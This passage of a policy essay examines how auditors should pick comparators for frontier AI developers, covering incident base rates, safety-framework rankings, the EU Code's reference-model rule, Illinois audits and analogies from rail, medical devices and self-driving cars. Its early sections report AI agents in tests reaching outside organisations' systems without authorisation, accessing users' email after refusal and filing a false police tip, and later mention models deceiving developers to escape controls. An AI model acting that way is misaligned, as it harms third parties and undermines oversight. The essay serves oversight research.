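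None of these classes fits very well. Nvidia is mainly a chip maker, and some of the smaller companies may never have run a test in which a model could break out. The best class would probably be developers that test capable agents on hacking tasks, but there is no public list of them.

The intervals are also too narrow because they treat the cases as independent. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. Associated Press names the startup Irregular as the tester in Meta's and Google's cases, and Irregular said that Meta's case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. So three of the four developers may be in the count partly because they hired the same firm.

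A looser definition that also counts attempts reported by outsiders would add a fifth developer, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), an Israeli news report, describes research reporting that the company's Grok agents tried to reach users' emails and calendars after the users had refused. The share would then rise to 5 of 6 (36% to nearly 100%) or 5 of 13 (14% to 68%). But the same rule would require a search for outside reports about every other company.

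### Who looks and who tells

A developer appears in the count only if someone noticed an incident and the developer then admitted it, so not checking can leave a developer with a cleaner record. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic checked its records because of OpenAI's disclosure. It found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of records that its first search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

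Victims often can't supply the missing information. In October, India's cybersecurity agency announced that AI companies had told it that models had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and testing. *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026) reports that none of those organisations had detected this. The agency didn't name the AI companies, so the cases can't be added to any developer's record.

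Suppose one developer has four incidents, finds three and reports them. Another has 12, checks only a tenth of its records, finds one and doesn't report it. The public sees three incidents at the more careful company and none at the one that had three times as many. Ranking developers by reported incidents would wrongly make the second look safer, and would give both a reason to stop looking for incidents.

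A developer's silence is stronger evidence that it had no incident if it would probably have found and disclosed one. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a developer has had an incident, and it announces none. If it would have found and disclosed an incident 80% of the time, the chance falls to 17%. If it would have done so only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 44%. The count of 4 developers out of 13 with a confirmed incident is therefore better read as a minimum, since some of the other nine may not have searched for one.

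A developer's silence about problems isn't necessarily a good sign. An outside security firm found that links made by SpaceXSI's Grok Build tool had exposed sensitive data, including the company's own. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reports the firm's complaint that SpaceXSI didn't respond until the researchers tagged Elon Musk on X. A badly designed link is a different failure from a model breaking into a system, but the case suggests that outsiders can find serious problems at a company before it reports any.

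In October, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. This should give developers less reason to keep quiet about incidents they know of, though it could also discourage them from looking for others.

### Incidents per run

An obvious correction is to divide incidents by the number of test runs the developer searched. Anthropic seems to be the only developer to have published both figures. Its first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or 2.1 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 6.2. A developer that searched ten times as many runs and found ten times as many incidents would have the same rate, so it wouldn't look worse for having searched more.

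But the rate depends on what counts as one incident. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that the three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Counting runs doubles the rate to 4.3 per 100,000.

The rate depends even more on which runs go into the denominator. Anthropic's first search covered cybersecurity tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. Its later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web. Dividing all four incidents by that number gives less than one per 100 million, but most of those transcripts presumably gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone. In the AI Security Institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with live internet, a rate nearly 4,000 times that of Anthropic's first search. The two sets of tests used different models and counted different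 behaviour, but much of the gap probably reflects how often the models could reach the internet.

A developer could also halve its rate by running twice as many harmless tests. To prevent this, an outside auditor could take from each developer only runs in which the model really had internet access, and search them in the same way. She could also add mock incidents to the records before the search to estimate how many real ones it misses, though mock incidents may be easier to spot.

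A rate also gives every incident equal weight. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Few people would consider that as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor would have to report severity separately or weight incidents by it, and the choice of weights could easily determine which developer looks worse.

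### Twelve frameworks and a low top mark

While incident counts describe past failures, Stelling and colleagues assessed what developers promise to do about risk. They scored the twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, and a firm commitment scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

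| Company | Overall score | Confirmed a break-in by its model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | No |
| Meta | 21% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | No |
| Amazon | 18% | No |
| xAI | 16% | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No |
| Magic | 11% | No |
| Naver | 10% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No |

Anthropic comes first, with nearly twice the median score of 18%, but it gets only 34% of the available marks. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would score 54%. In a press release, Anthropic could therefore truthfully describe its framework as the best of twelve, as reaching 63% of the peer ceiling, or as meeting 34% of the fixed standard.

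Some of the low marks matter a great deal for judging safety. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, which leaves auditors without a clear limit to check. Almost no company had a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. A company can rank first among the twelve on all three measures and still give an auditor very little to check.

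A score of 34% doesn't show that Anthropic is unsafe. Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational and think low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored documents, so a company with good practices and vague paperwork would do badly. A company can also fall short of its written commitments. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. In February 2026, Anthropic also replaced the document they had scored.

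### Should a high rank count as evidence?

Ranking developers against each other is useful because nobody knows what framework score corresponds to an acceptable risk, so a fixed pass mark, such as 60%, would be arbitrary. A rank also helps a hospital that has decided to buy an AI system choose between suppliers. Comparisons also make low scores harder to excuse. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk while the median company scored zero, so other companies can't easily claim that such an appointment is impractical. Stelling and colleagues expect public comparison to encourage improvement, because companies care about their reputations with recruits and regulators.

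The main objection is that one developer comes first even if all twelve are unsafe. Suppose that either all of them are safe or none is, and that the ranking is random. Each developer then has a 1 in 12 chance of coming first in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and first place is no evidence of safety. Rank is evidence of safety only to the extent that developers differ in safety and the ranking tracks those differences.

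The ranking may not reflect them well. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it looked at more than the frameworks. The grades also involve judgement. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising a company's grades on three of them from 25% to 50% would add more than a point to its total, enough to reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind or of Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

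The incidents don't support the ranking either. The four developers that confirmed break-ins score 27% on average, against 15% for the other eight. If scores and incidents were unrelated, four companies would rank this high less than 1% of the time. This is probably because the developers with the most capable models write longer policies, run more dangerous tests and disclose more of what goes wrong, not because good frameworks cause break-ins. If so, it is hard to tell from either list whether a higher-ranked developer is safer.

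I would treat a high rank as weak evidence that a developer takes more care than its peers, and as good evidence that those peers could do more. A high rank can't show that a developer's risk is below a limit. To judge that, an auditor needs to know the limit and whether the developer follows its own framework, including when it tests unreleased models.

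## Comparators that existing rules prescribe

Most AI laws give an auditor neither a limit nor a model to compare with. The most detailed exception is a European Union code of practice, which lets a developer skip some outside scrutiny if a new model is similar enough to one that already counts as safe. Regulators of railways, medical devices and automated vehicles also prescribe comparators.

### The EU's safe reference models

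The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

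*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Before releasing a model, a developer normally has to test it for each risk, bring in outside evaluators, decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The developer can do less if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model".

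A model can be a safe reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or it has been through the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office.
- The developer making the comparison can see enough of its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

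The AI Office has to receive the report but doesn't have to approve it, so a reference model counts as safe on its developer's judgement. A model from before July 2025 may never have had a full assessment.

The visibility condition excludes most competitors' models. The Code assumes that developers can see enough of their own models, and of any model for which they have everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters. They would rarely have all of this for a rival's closed model. The condition therefore avoids much of the trouble that companies have in judging each other's safeguards from outside.

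The new model must then pass a comparison with the reference. After looking for ways the new model could cause harm, the developer must not foresee any scenario materially different from those for the reference. The new model must score no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, meaning a quick test of dangerous abilities. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and have no other reason to expect an increase.

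A flagship model that is more capable than anything its developer has released will usually fail the rule's benchmark condition, so the rule is more useful for smaller, cheaper models and modest updates.

### One small model, four comparisons

Suppose Larkspur has put its flagship model through the full assessment, judged all four risks acceptable and submitted its report. It now wants to sell a smaller model, partly for automated sales calls. The benchmark scores below are hypothetical.

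| Risk | Flagship | Small model | Similarly safe or safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and similar weapons | 55% | 44% | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 62% | 41% | Yes |
| Loss of control | 38% | 39% | Doubtful |
| Manipulation | 50% | 57% | No |

The small model fails on manipulation for two reasons, either of which would be enough. It scores higher than the flagship, and its ability to telephone a million people at once as a salesman creates a new scenario. For weapons and cyberattacks, Larkspur finds no new scenario and uses the same safeguards as before, so the small model passes. If Larkspur let customers run the model on their own computers, where they could switch off its filters, it could fail on cyberattacks despite scoring much lower than the flagship.

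Loss of control is harder to judge because the scores are close. The Code allows a score that is higher by a "negligible margin of error", and lets developers disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk. But it also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for measurement errors and gaps in what the developer knows. The first margin supports accepting the slightly higher score and the second supports rejecting it, and the Code puts no number on either.

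If each score comes from a separate sample of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points below the flagship to 5 points above it. Larkspur could call a 1-point gap negligible. A cautious auditor could answer that the interval would exclude an increase only if the small model scored more than 4 points below the flagship. The text supports both readings, though the cautious one seems closer to its purpose.

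### What the status removes

If a model is similarly safe for a given risk, its developer doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. After release, the developer also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study that risk, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report either. For its most capable models, it can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office, but only if the model is similarly safe for every risk the developer has identified.

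Larkspur would therefore not need outside evaluators for weapons and cyberattacks, but it would still need them for manipulation, and for loss of control if it follows the cautious reading. It would also have to keep sending updates if the small model is among its most capable. It would still have to look for risks, run its own tests, report serious incidents and send the AI Office an initial report that justifies each comparison.

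The choice of comparator therefore decides whether an independent audit happens. Skipping the audit makes sense for a weakened copy of a model that outsiders have already examined, because evaluators are scarce and would mostly repeat earlier work. But Larkspur makes the comparison itself, and it no longer has to hire the evaluators who are best placed to notice a mistake in it or a flaw that both models share.

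If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the Code requires the developer to find another safe reference or complete everything it had skipped. Suppose researchers discover in March that a simple trick gets the flagship to plan attacks on power grids, so it loses its status as a reference for cyberattacks. Larkspur has until September to do one or the other for the small model. An old Larkspur model with a cyber score of 35% wouldn't qualify, because the small model scores higher, at 41%. Larkspur would probably have to bring in outside evaluators.

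Six months is a long time to keep selling a model after the reason for exempting it has gone. However, that period only covers missing evidence about the small model. If Larkspur learns that the same trick works on the small model, it can't wait until September, because it has to add safeguards, restrict sales or withdraw a model whenever the model's risks are no longer acceptable.

### Whether comparisons can form a chain

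No clause explicitly specifies whether a model accepted by comparison can become a reference. If the small model could become the reference for a later model, and that one for the next, the increases that developers may disregard could add up.

The text suggests that a model accepted by comparison with a reference model cannot serve as a reference itself. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. When a reference loses its status, developers must complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment for the models that relied on it. This wording implies that a model accepted by comparison has not completed the full assessment, at least for the risks where it used an exemption. A developer could reply that the exemptions are part of the assessment, so a model that lawfully skips a step has still completed it. The AI Office could settle the question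 by clarifying the wording.

On the stricter reading, Larkspur has to use a fully assessed model, or one from before July 2025, as the reference for every comparison. This keeps errors from accumulating through a line of exempt models. Risk could still rise from flagship to flagship, because each one can become a reference after its own assessment. The test of acceptable risk limits this rise, and Samwald and colleagues leave the content of that test largely to developers. For the four specified risks, a developer has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable. The Code doesn't set the tiers or choose a baseline such as the world without AI.

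### A different rule for stolen models

For security, the Code uses another comparator. Developers normally have to protect a model against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

This downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, and its maker doesn't have to have signed the Code. One powerful public release by any company can therefore end the duty to guard all weaker models. This is a post-AI baseline, and in practice it can only loosen, because nobody can recall a downloadable model.

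The clause also lacks a method for comparing models with different strengths. Suppose Larkspur's model is worse than a public one at programming and mathematics but better at designing proteins. Its capabilities are inferior on average, yet a thief interested in biology would have good reason to steal it. Applying the test separately to each dangerous ability, as the Code already does for reference models, would solve this.

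### Humans, versions and similar models

Developers who sign the Code also have to report how a model's scores compare with human baselines (where these apply), across model versions, and across test settings. "Versions" means variants of one model, such as copies with different tools or safeguards, so the rule doesn't clearly require developers to compare scores with those of last year's model. A separate clause requires only a high-level description of how the model differs from the developer's other released models. A reader might have to work out from several reports whether Larkspur's models were getting riskier.

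Two less prominent clauses in the Code concern the other reference classes. One lists a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" as an example of a reason for a developer to update its own report, so an incident at one company can count as evidence about another. The other requires developers to consider the uncertainty of their assessments when deciding how much margin to leave below their limits, and gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what to consider. This comes close to prescribing a calibration class, but the Code doesn't require anyone to assemble one.

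### American audits of the developer's own rules

Illinois goes further than the EU in requiring audits but prescribes less about comparators. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to DLA Piper (2026), it is the only American AI law that requires outside audits.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's main section, which requires it to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer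 decides that a model could be dangerous. The Act doesn't set a threshold for danger or specify what to compare the model with.

Suppose two developers, Larkspur and Tansy, release equally capable models. Under Larkspur's framework, a model counts as dangerous if it helps attackers much more than rival models do. Tansy's framework instead compares the model with a world without AI. Larkspur can comply without adding safeguards, while Tansy has to add several. If Tansy leaves one out, its auditor has to report the failure and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, although Tansy's model may still be better protected than Larkspur's. Tansy could switch to Larkspur's comparator if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

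The Act does contain one baseline, in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model's material contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Larkspur's model therefore doesn't create a catastrophic risk by repeating weapon-making instructions that a library book also contains, but the exclusion doesn't apply if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

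The Act's comparator works as a pre-AI baseline, but only for information. It doesn't help an auditor judge an agent that carries out a cyberattack by itself. The Act also doesn't specify whether a web page that a model wrote counts as a source other than a model.

The definition of a reportable incident also affects future base rates. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. This exemption is fair to developers who test thoroughly, but it means that the state's incident counts and developers' own test results will describe different kinds of cases, so dividing one by the other would not give a valid rate.

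Other states' laws leave the choice of comparator just as open. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Those laws also require developers to publish a framework, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois added the annual audit.

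Two California bills on AI auditors did not specify a comparator. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, with each body proposing its own approach to risk. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers. Virginia has asked officials to study the same idea.

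The White House accord of September 2026 is looser still. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is a voluntary agreement with six companies. The signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The auditor or evaluator assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

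Checking whether controls operate as intended compares a company with its own intentions, so a company that intends to catch only half of all dangerous requests, and does, meets the standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If those standards match what most of the six companies already do, the accord will in effect compare each company with its competitors.

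### Railways: at least as safe as a system still fit for approval

Under EU Regulation 402/2013, rail engineers can show that a significant change is safe enough by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the new system with a similar existing one, or estimating the risk explicitly. If they choose comparison, the new system must be at least as safe as the existing one. France has a broader rule for trams, metros and similar systems, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones.

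The regulation requires the reference system to have proved acceptably safe in use, to have similar functions and interfaces, and to run under similar operating and environmental conditions. The reference system must also still qualify for approval. A signalling system that met the standards of 1985 but would fail today's can't justify a new one, however many years it has run without an accident. The EU's AI Code doesn't explicitly require this, although a developer could no longer use an old model as its reference if that model's risks came to look unacceptable.

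When a railway company decides whether a change is significant enough for this procedure, the regulation also says it has to consider the change together with recent safety-related changes that it treated as insignificant. A company that lengthens a train's stopping distance by a few metres in each of five updates is supposed to consider all five together. Engineers who estimate risk explicitly can use a fixed target for technical systems of at most one failure per billion operating hours, for failures that could directly cause a catastrophic accident.

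Andrew Evans of Imperial College London compiled data on fatal train collisions and derailments in Europe since 1980 and found that their rate per train-kilometre has fallen by roughly 5% a year since 1990. The comparison rule explains little of this fall, which began long before the EU adopted the first version of the procedure in 2009. Automatic braking systems probably contributed more. Still, the data suggest that a rule of "at least as safe" can coexist with steady improvement.

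A 2013 train crash near Santiago de Compostela in Spain shows why the conditions of use matter. The train entered a curve with a limit of 80 km/h at more than twice that speed, and about 80 people died. The automatic system that supervised speed on the new line ended before the curve. There, the train relied on an older warning system that railways across Spain had used for decades, but that wasn't set up to slow a fast train for this curve. The older system's long service elsewhere was weak evidence of its safety in a place where drivers had to brake from 200 km/h by themselves. The operator later added beacons to enforce the braking.

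### Medical devices: equivalent to something already sold

In the United States, most moderate-risk medical devices reach the market by comparison with an existing device. Under the 510(k) procedure, which dates from a 1976 law, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison, so a chain of comparisons can span decades.

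Many chains start with devices sold before 1976, which nobody had to assess when the law took effect. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded in 2011 that clearance through such a chain is not a judgement that a device is safe, and recommended replacing the procedure. The EU Code accepts models from before July 2025 as references, which raises a similar but smaller problem. These older models can't serve as references for a new model that scores higher than they do, so they will become less useful as AI improves.

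DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket, shows how long a chain can get. Surgeons began implanting it in American patients without a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, traced the chain back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Some of the early metal hips in the chain had gone out of use because they failed too often. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, when British data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

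Surgical mesh has a similar history. In a 2018 study in *PLoS One*, Zargar and Carr traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 back to just six products from before 1976. About 16% of the 77 had a link to meshes that manufacturers had withdrawn for flaws in design or material.

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Kadakia and colleagues tested whether devices are more likely to be recalled when their predicates have been. They identified the predicates of 127 out of 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. For 56 of the 127 (44%), at least one predicate had also had a Class I recall. The recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have used a predicate with a known Class I recall. Some of this difference may be because certain products are hard to make safely whatever predicate the manufacturer cites,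 but a recalled predicate is at least a strong warning sign.

US law makes it easy to ignore this warning. A device stops being eligible as a predicate if the FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded, but most recalls are voluntary and leave the device eligible. A recall also doesn't automatically reopen the clearance of later devices that relied on the recalled one, directly or indirectly. The EU Code is better designed on this point, because when a reference model loses its status, the models that relied on it lose their exemptions unless they find a new reference within six months.

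Defenders of the procedure can point out that most cleared devices never have a serious recall, and that requiring a new clinical trial for every redesigned catheter would delay useful improvements. The FDA has also moved partly away from chains of predicates. Since 2019, manufacturers of some well-understood devices have been able to show that they meet fixed performance criteria instead of testing against a predicate. In 2023, the agency's draft guidance encouraged manufacturers to choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

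### Automated vehicles: as safe as a careful driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses human drivers as the comparator for self-driving cars. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. A vehicle could meet the first aim and still undermine the second if people used it instead of trains, which are much safer than cars.

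The most discussed alternative was the average driver. But the average crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a machine could crash less often than average and still drive worse than most people do on a normal day.

American data suggest how much the choice of comparator can matter. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same cities. In an earlier simulation of fatal crashes, Waymo researchers compared its software with a modelled driver who is never impaired and never looks away. The modelled driver would have avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software 75%. Waymo's lead looks much smaller against the attentive driver, although the figures aren't directly comparable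 because one study used real roads and the other reconstructed crashes. Both studies come from Waymo, which has an interest in the results.

Averages can also hide mistakes that a careful driver would be very unlikely to make, such as driving on with someone under the car. In September 2023, Waymo's rival Cruise reported, perhaps correctly, that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. The next month in San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later.

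The "careful and competent" driver standard is vague without numbers. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping includes a model of such a driver for when another car cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, in which time a car at 60 km/h travels about 19 metres. If a driver with these reactions could have avoided the crash, the automated car has to avoid it too. This gives testers a clear pass mark, but only for situations that someone has modelled, and no such model would have covered a pedestrian trapped under a car.

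Nobody can yet judge the British standard by its results, because the government planned to start the full authorisation scheme only in the second half of 2027. One advantage over a comparison with products already on sale is that the standard set by careful drivers doesn't drop when a manufacturer releases a bad car. But it depends on having millions of people who already do the same job. Auditors can use human baselines for many of the tasks an AI model performs, but they have no careful and competent human to compare it with when it answers questions from 100 million people a day, including some who want to build weapons.

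## Whether regulators should prescribe the classes

European rail engineers choose a comparator within limits the law sets, and British makers of self-driving cars will have to use the comparator the law names. The law mostly gives AI auditors neither limits nor a named comparator. Regulators could name the reference class, set rules only for how auditors choose and report it, or leave the choice to each auditor.

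### Three positions

A regulator that prescribed the reference class might order auditors to compare every model's cyber risk with the risk in a world that has only the AI of 2023. The argument for this is that the baseline partly determines how much risk the public has to bear. An auditor can measure that risk, but she has no authority to decide how much is acceptable, especially while the developer is paying her. Raman and colleagues come closest to this position. They argue that companies can't set risk tolerances alone, partly because damage that a rich country could absorb may be catastrophic elsewhere. They also cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. But they were writing about limits on risk, and a third party needn't be a regulator, so applying their argument to comparison classes goes beyond what they wrote.

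Others would prescribe the procedure but let auditors choose the class. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process and apply criteria written in advance, but to choose their own metrics and methods. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a government guide, argues that consistent reporting helps regulators compare systems and helps other evaluators repeat the tests. Together, these sources suggest a rule requiring auditors to choose a class by a published procedure and report it in a standard form. None of them proposes the whole rule, so this position is also partly a reconstruction.

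The argument for letting the auditor choose the class is that she knows things the regulator doesn't. Suppose she discovers during an audit that Larkspur trained its model on the outputs of another company's model that later proved unsafe. Other models trained that way are probably the most informative class, and a rule written two years earlier wouldn't have named it. She should still have to give her reasons so that others can challenge them.

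Several bodies leave this kind of choice open, though none has argued specifically for a free choice of reference class. NIST, the American standards agency, has proposed a standard for AI testing that would help people design their own tests without prescribing detailed methods. The Frontier Model Forum favours "fit-for-purpose" assessments by third parties. California has enacted SB 813, a voluntary scheme for designating auditors, which takes effect in January. According to the California State Senate, these auditors must have expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. The law could still lead to prescribed classes. A State Assembly analysis defines one kind of audit as an assessment under an "advanced safety standard", and such a standard could specify a class.

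### What a free choice is worth

Suppose an unsafe developer has a 20% chance of looking acceptable against any one class. If the regulator names the class, 20% of unsafe developers pass. If someone can try five classes and report only the best result, an unsafe developer fails only when it looks bad against all five. If the verdicts are independent, that happens 0.8^5, or 33%, of the time, so 67% of unsafe developers pass. With ten classes, 89% pass.

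Each pass is then much weaker evidence. Suppose a safe developer looks acceptable against any one class 90% of the time, and an unsafe one 20% of the time. With a single named class, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and Ben, the auditor who started at 50%, raises his estimate that the developer is safe to 82% after a pass. With a free choice among five independent classes, almost every safe developer passes, but so do two thirds of the unsafe ones. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and Ben's estimate rises only to 60%.

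Real classes overlap, which reduces the advantage of choosing. Suppose that in a share c of cases all five classes give a single shared verdict, because they contain mostly the same models, and in the rest they give independent verdicts. The correlation between any two verdicts is then also c, and the chance that an unsafe developer finds a favourable class is 0.2c + 0.67(1 − c).

| Correlation | Unsafe developers that pass | Likelihood ratio | Ben's estimate after a pass |
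|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 2.9 | 74% |
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |

Other kinds of overlap with the same correlation give somewhat different figures, such as 39% instead of 44%. The correlation is probably high between two lists of leading developers that share most of their names. It could be much lower between a world without AI and today's market, so choosing the baseline freely may help an unsafe developer more than choosing the base-rate class freely.

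This can happen even when the auditor is honest. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examines research on methods for choosing a statistical model's variables, a field with no standard baselines. It warns that the choice of baselines can make a new method look substantially better, and that this isn't clearly unethical because there is always a rationale for leaving a baseline out. An auditor who tries five reference classes in good faith can likewise find a respectable reason to choose the one that gives her client the best result.

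### When the developer picks the auditor

Even auditors who never adjust their classes can give a developer the same advantage. Suppose each of five audit firms always uses one class, which it chose honestly and announced years ago. A developer can work out which firm's class makes it look best and hire that firm. If the verdicts are independent, an unsafe developer again has a 67% chance of finding a favourable class.

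The Illinois rule that an auditor's fee can't depend on the result wouldn't prevent this. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and that an auditor may expect future work to depend on favourable findings. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that AI auditing lacks fair ways to select and rotate audit firms. A regulator could remove the advantage by prescribing the class or by assigning audit firms to developers at random. Random assignment would bring an unsafe developer's chance back to 20% and still let each audit firm use its own class.

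But it wouldn't make the audits comparable. If Larkspur's auditor measures added risk against last year's model and Tansy's measures it against a world without AI, a hospital choosing between them can't tell which adds more risk. Ziosi and colleagues list comparable risk measurement as an open problem for standards and intergovernmental bodies as well as developers. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, thinks harmonised practices would improve the choice of baseline.

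Regulators in different countries could recreate the problem by naming different classes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), might be a suitable forum for agreeing on common classes. It brings together nine countries and the European Union to build internationally recognised ways of evaluating AI.

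Supporters of free choice could answer that competent auditors would mostly agree without a rule. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would test this claim. If ten firms examined the same file on Larkspur and nine reached the same verdict, a common class would add little. But if they split five to five, the result of a real audit would depend heavily on which firm the developer hired.

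### What could go wrong with a named class

A named comparator can become outdated. *Language Model Council* (2024), a study in which language models judge each other's answers, first compared all the models with OpenAI's GPT-4-0613. It found that a weak reference inflates the other models' scores and makes the best ones hard to tell apart, so it switched to a version of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. Safety comparisons can fail in the same way. If the reference model gives unsafe answers 40% of the time, models that do so 1% and 4% of the time both look excellent. NIST cites rapid change as its reason for not prescribing test methods.

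To keep a prescribed class from becoming outdated, a regulator can set a rule for choosing the comparator instead of naming a particular model, as AILuminate does when it uses the second-best accessible system. The regulator can also set dates for reviewing the rule. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes re-testing a model after any material change to its training, design, tools or release, and similar changes across the industry could prompt an early review. Age matters less for a fixed baseline, because its purpose is to keep measuring from the same point.

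Developers may also game a known comparator. If the rule compares each model with the developer's previous one, Larkspur could release a careless version in spring to make its autumn version look good. If the comparison uses a public set of tasks, Larkspur could train its model on those tasks. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's Law, which holds that when a metric becomes a compliance target, people optimise the metric instead of the outcome it was meant to measure.

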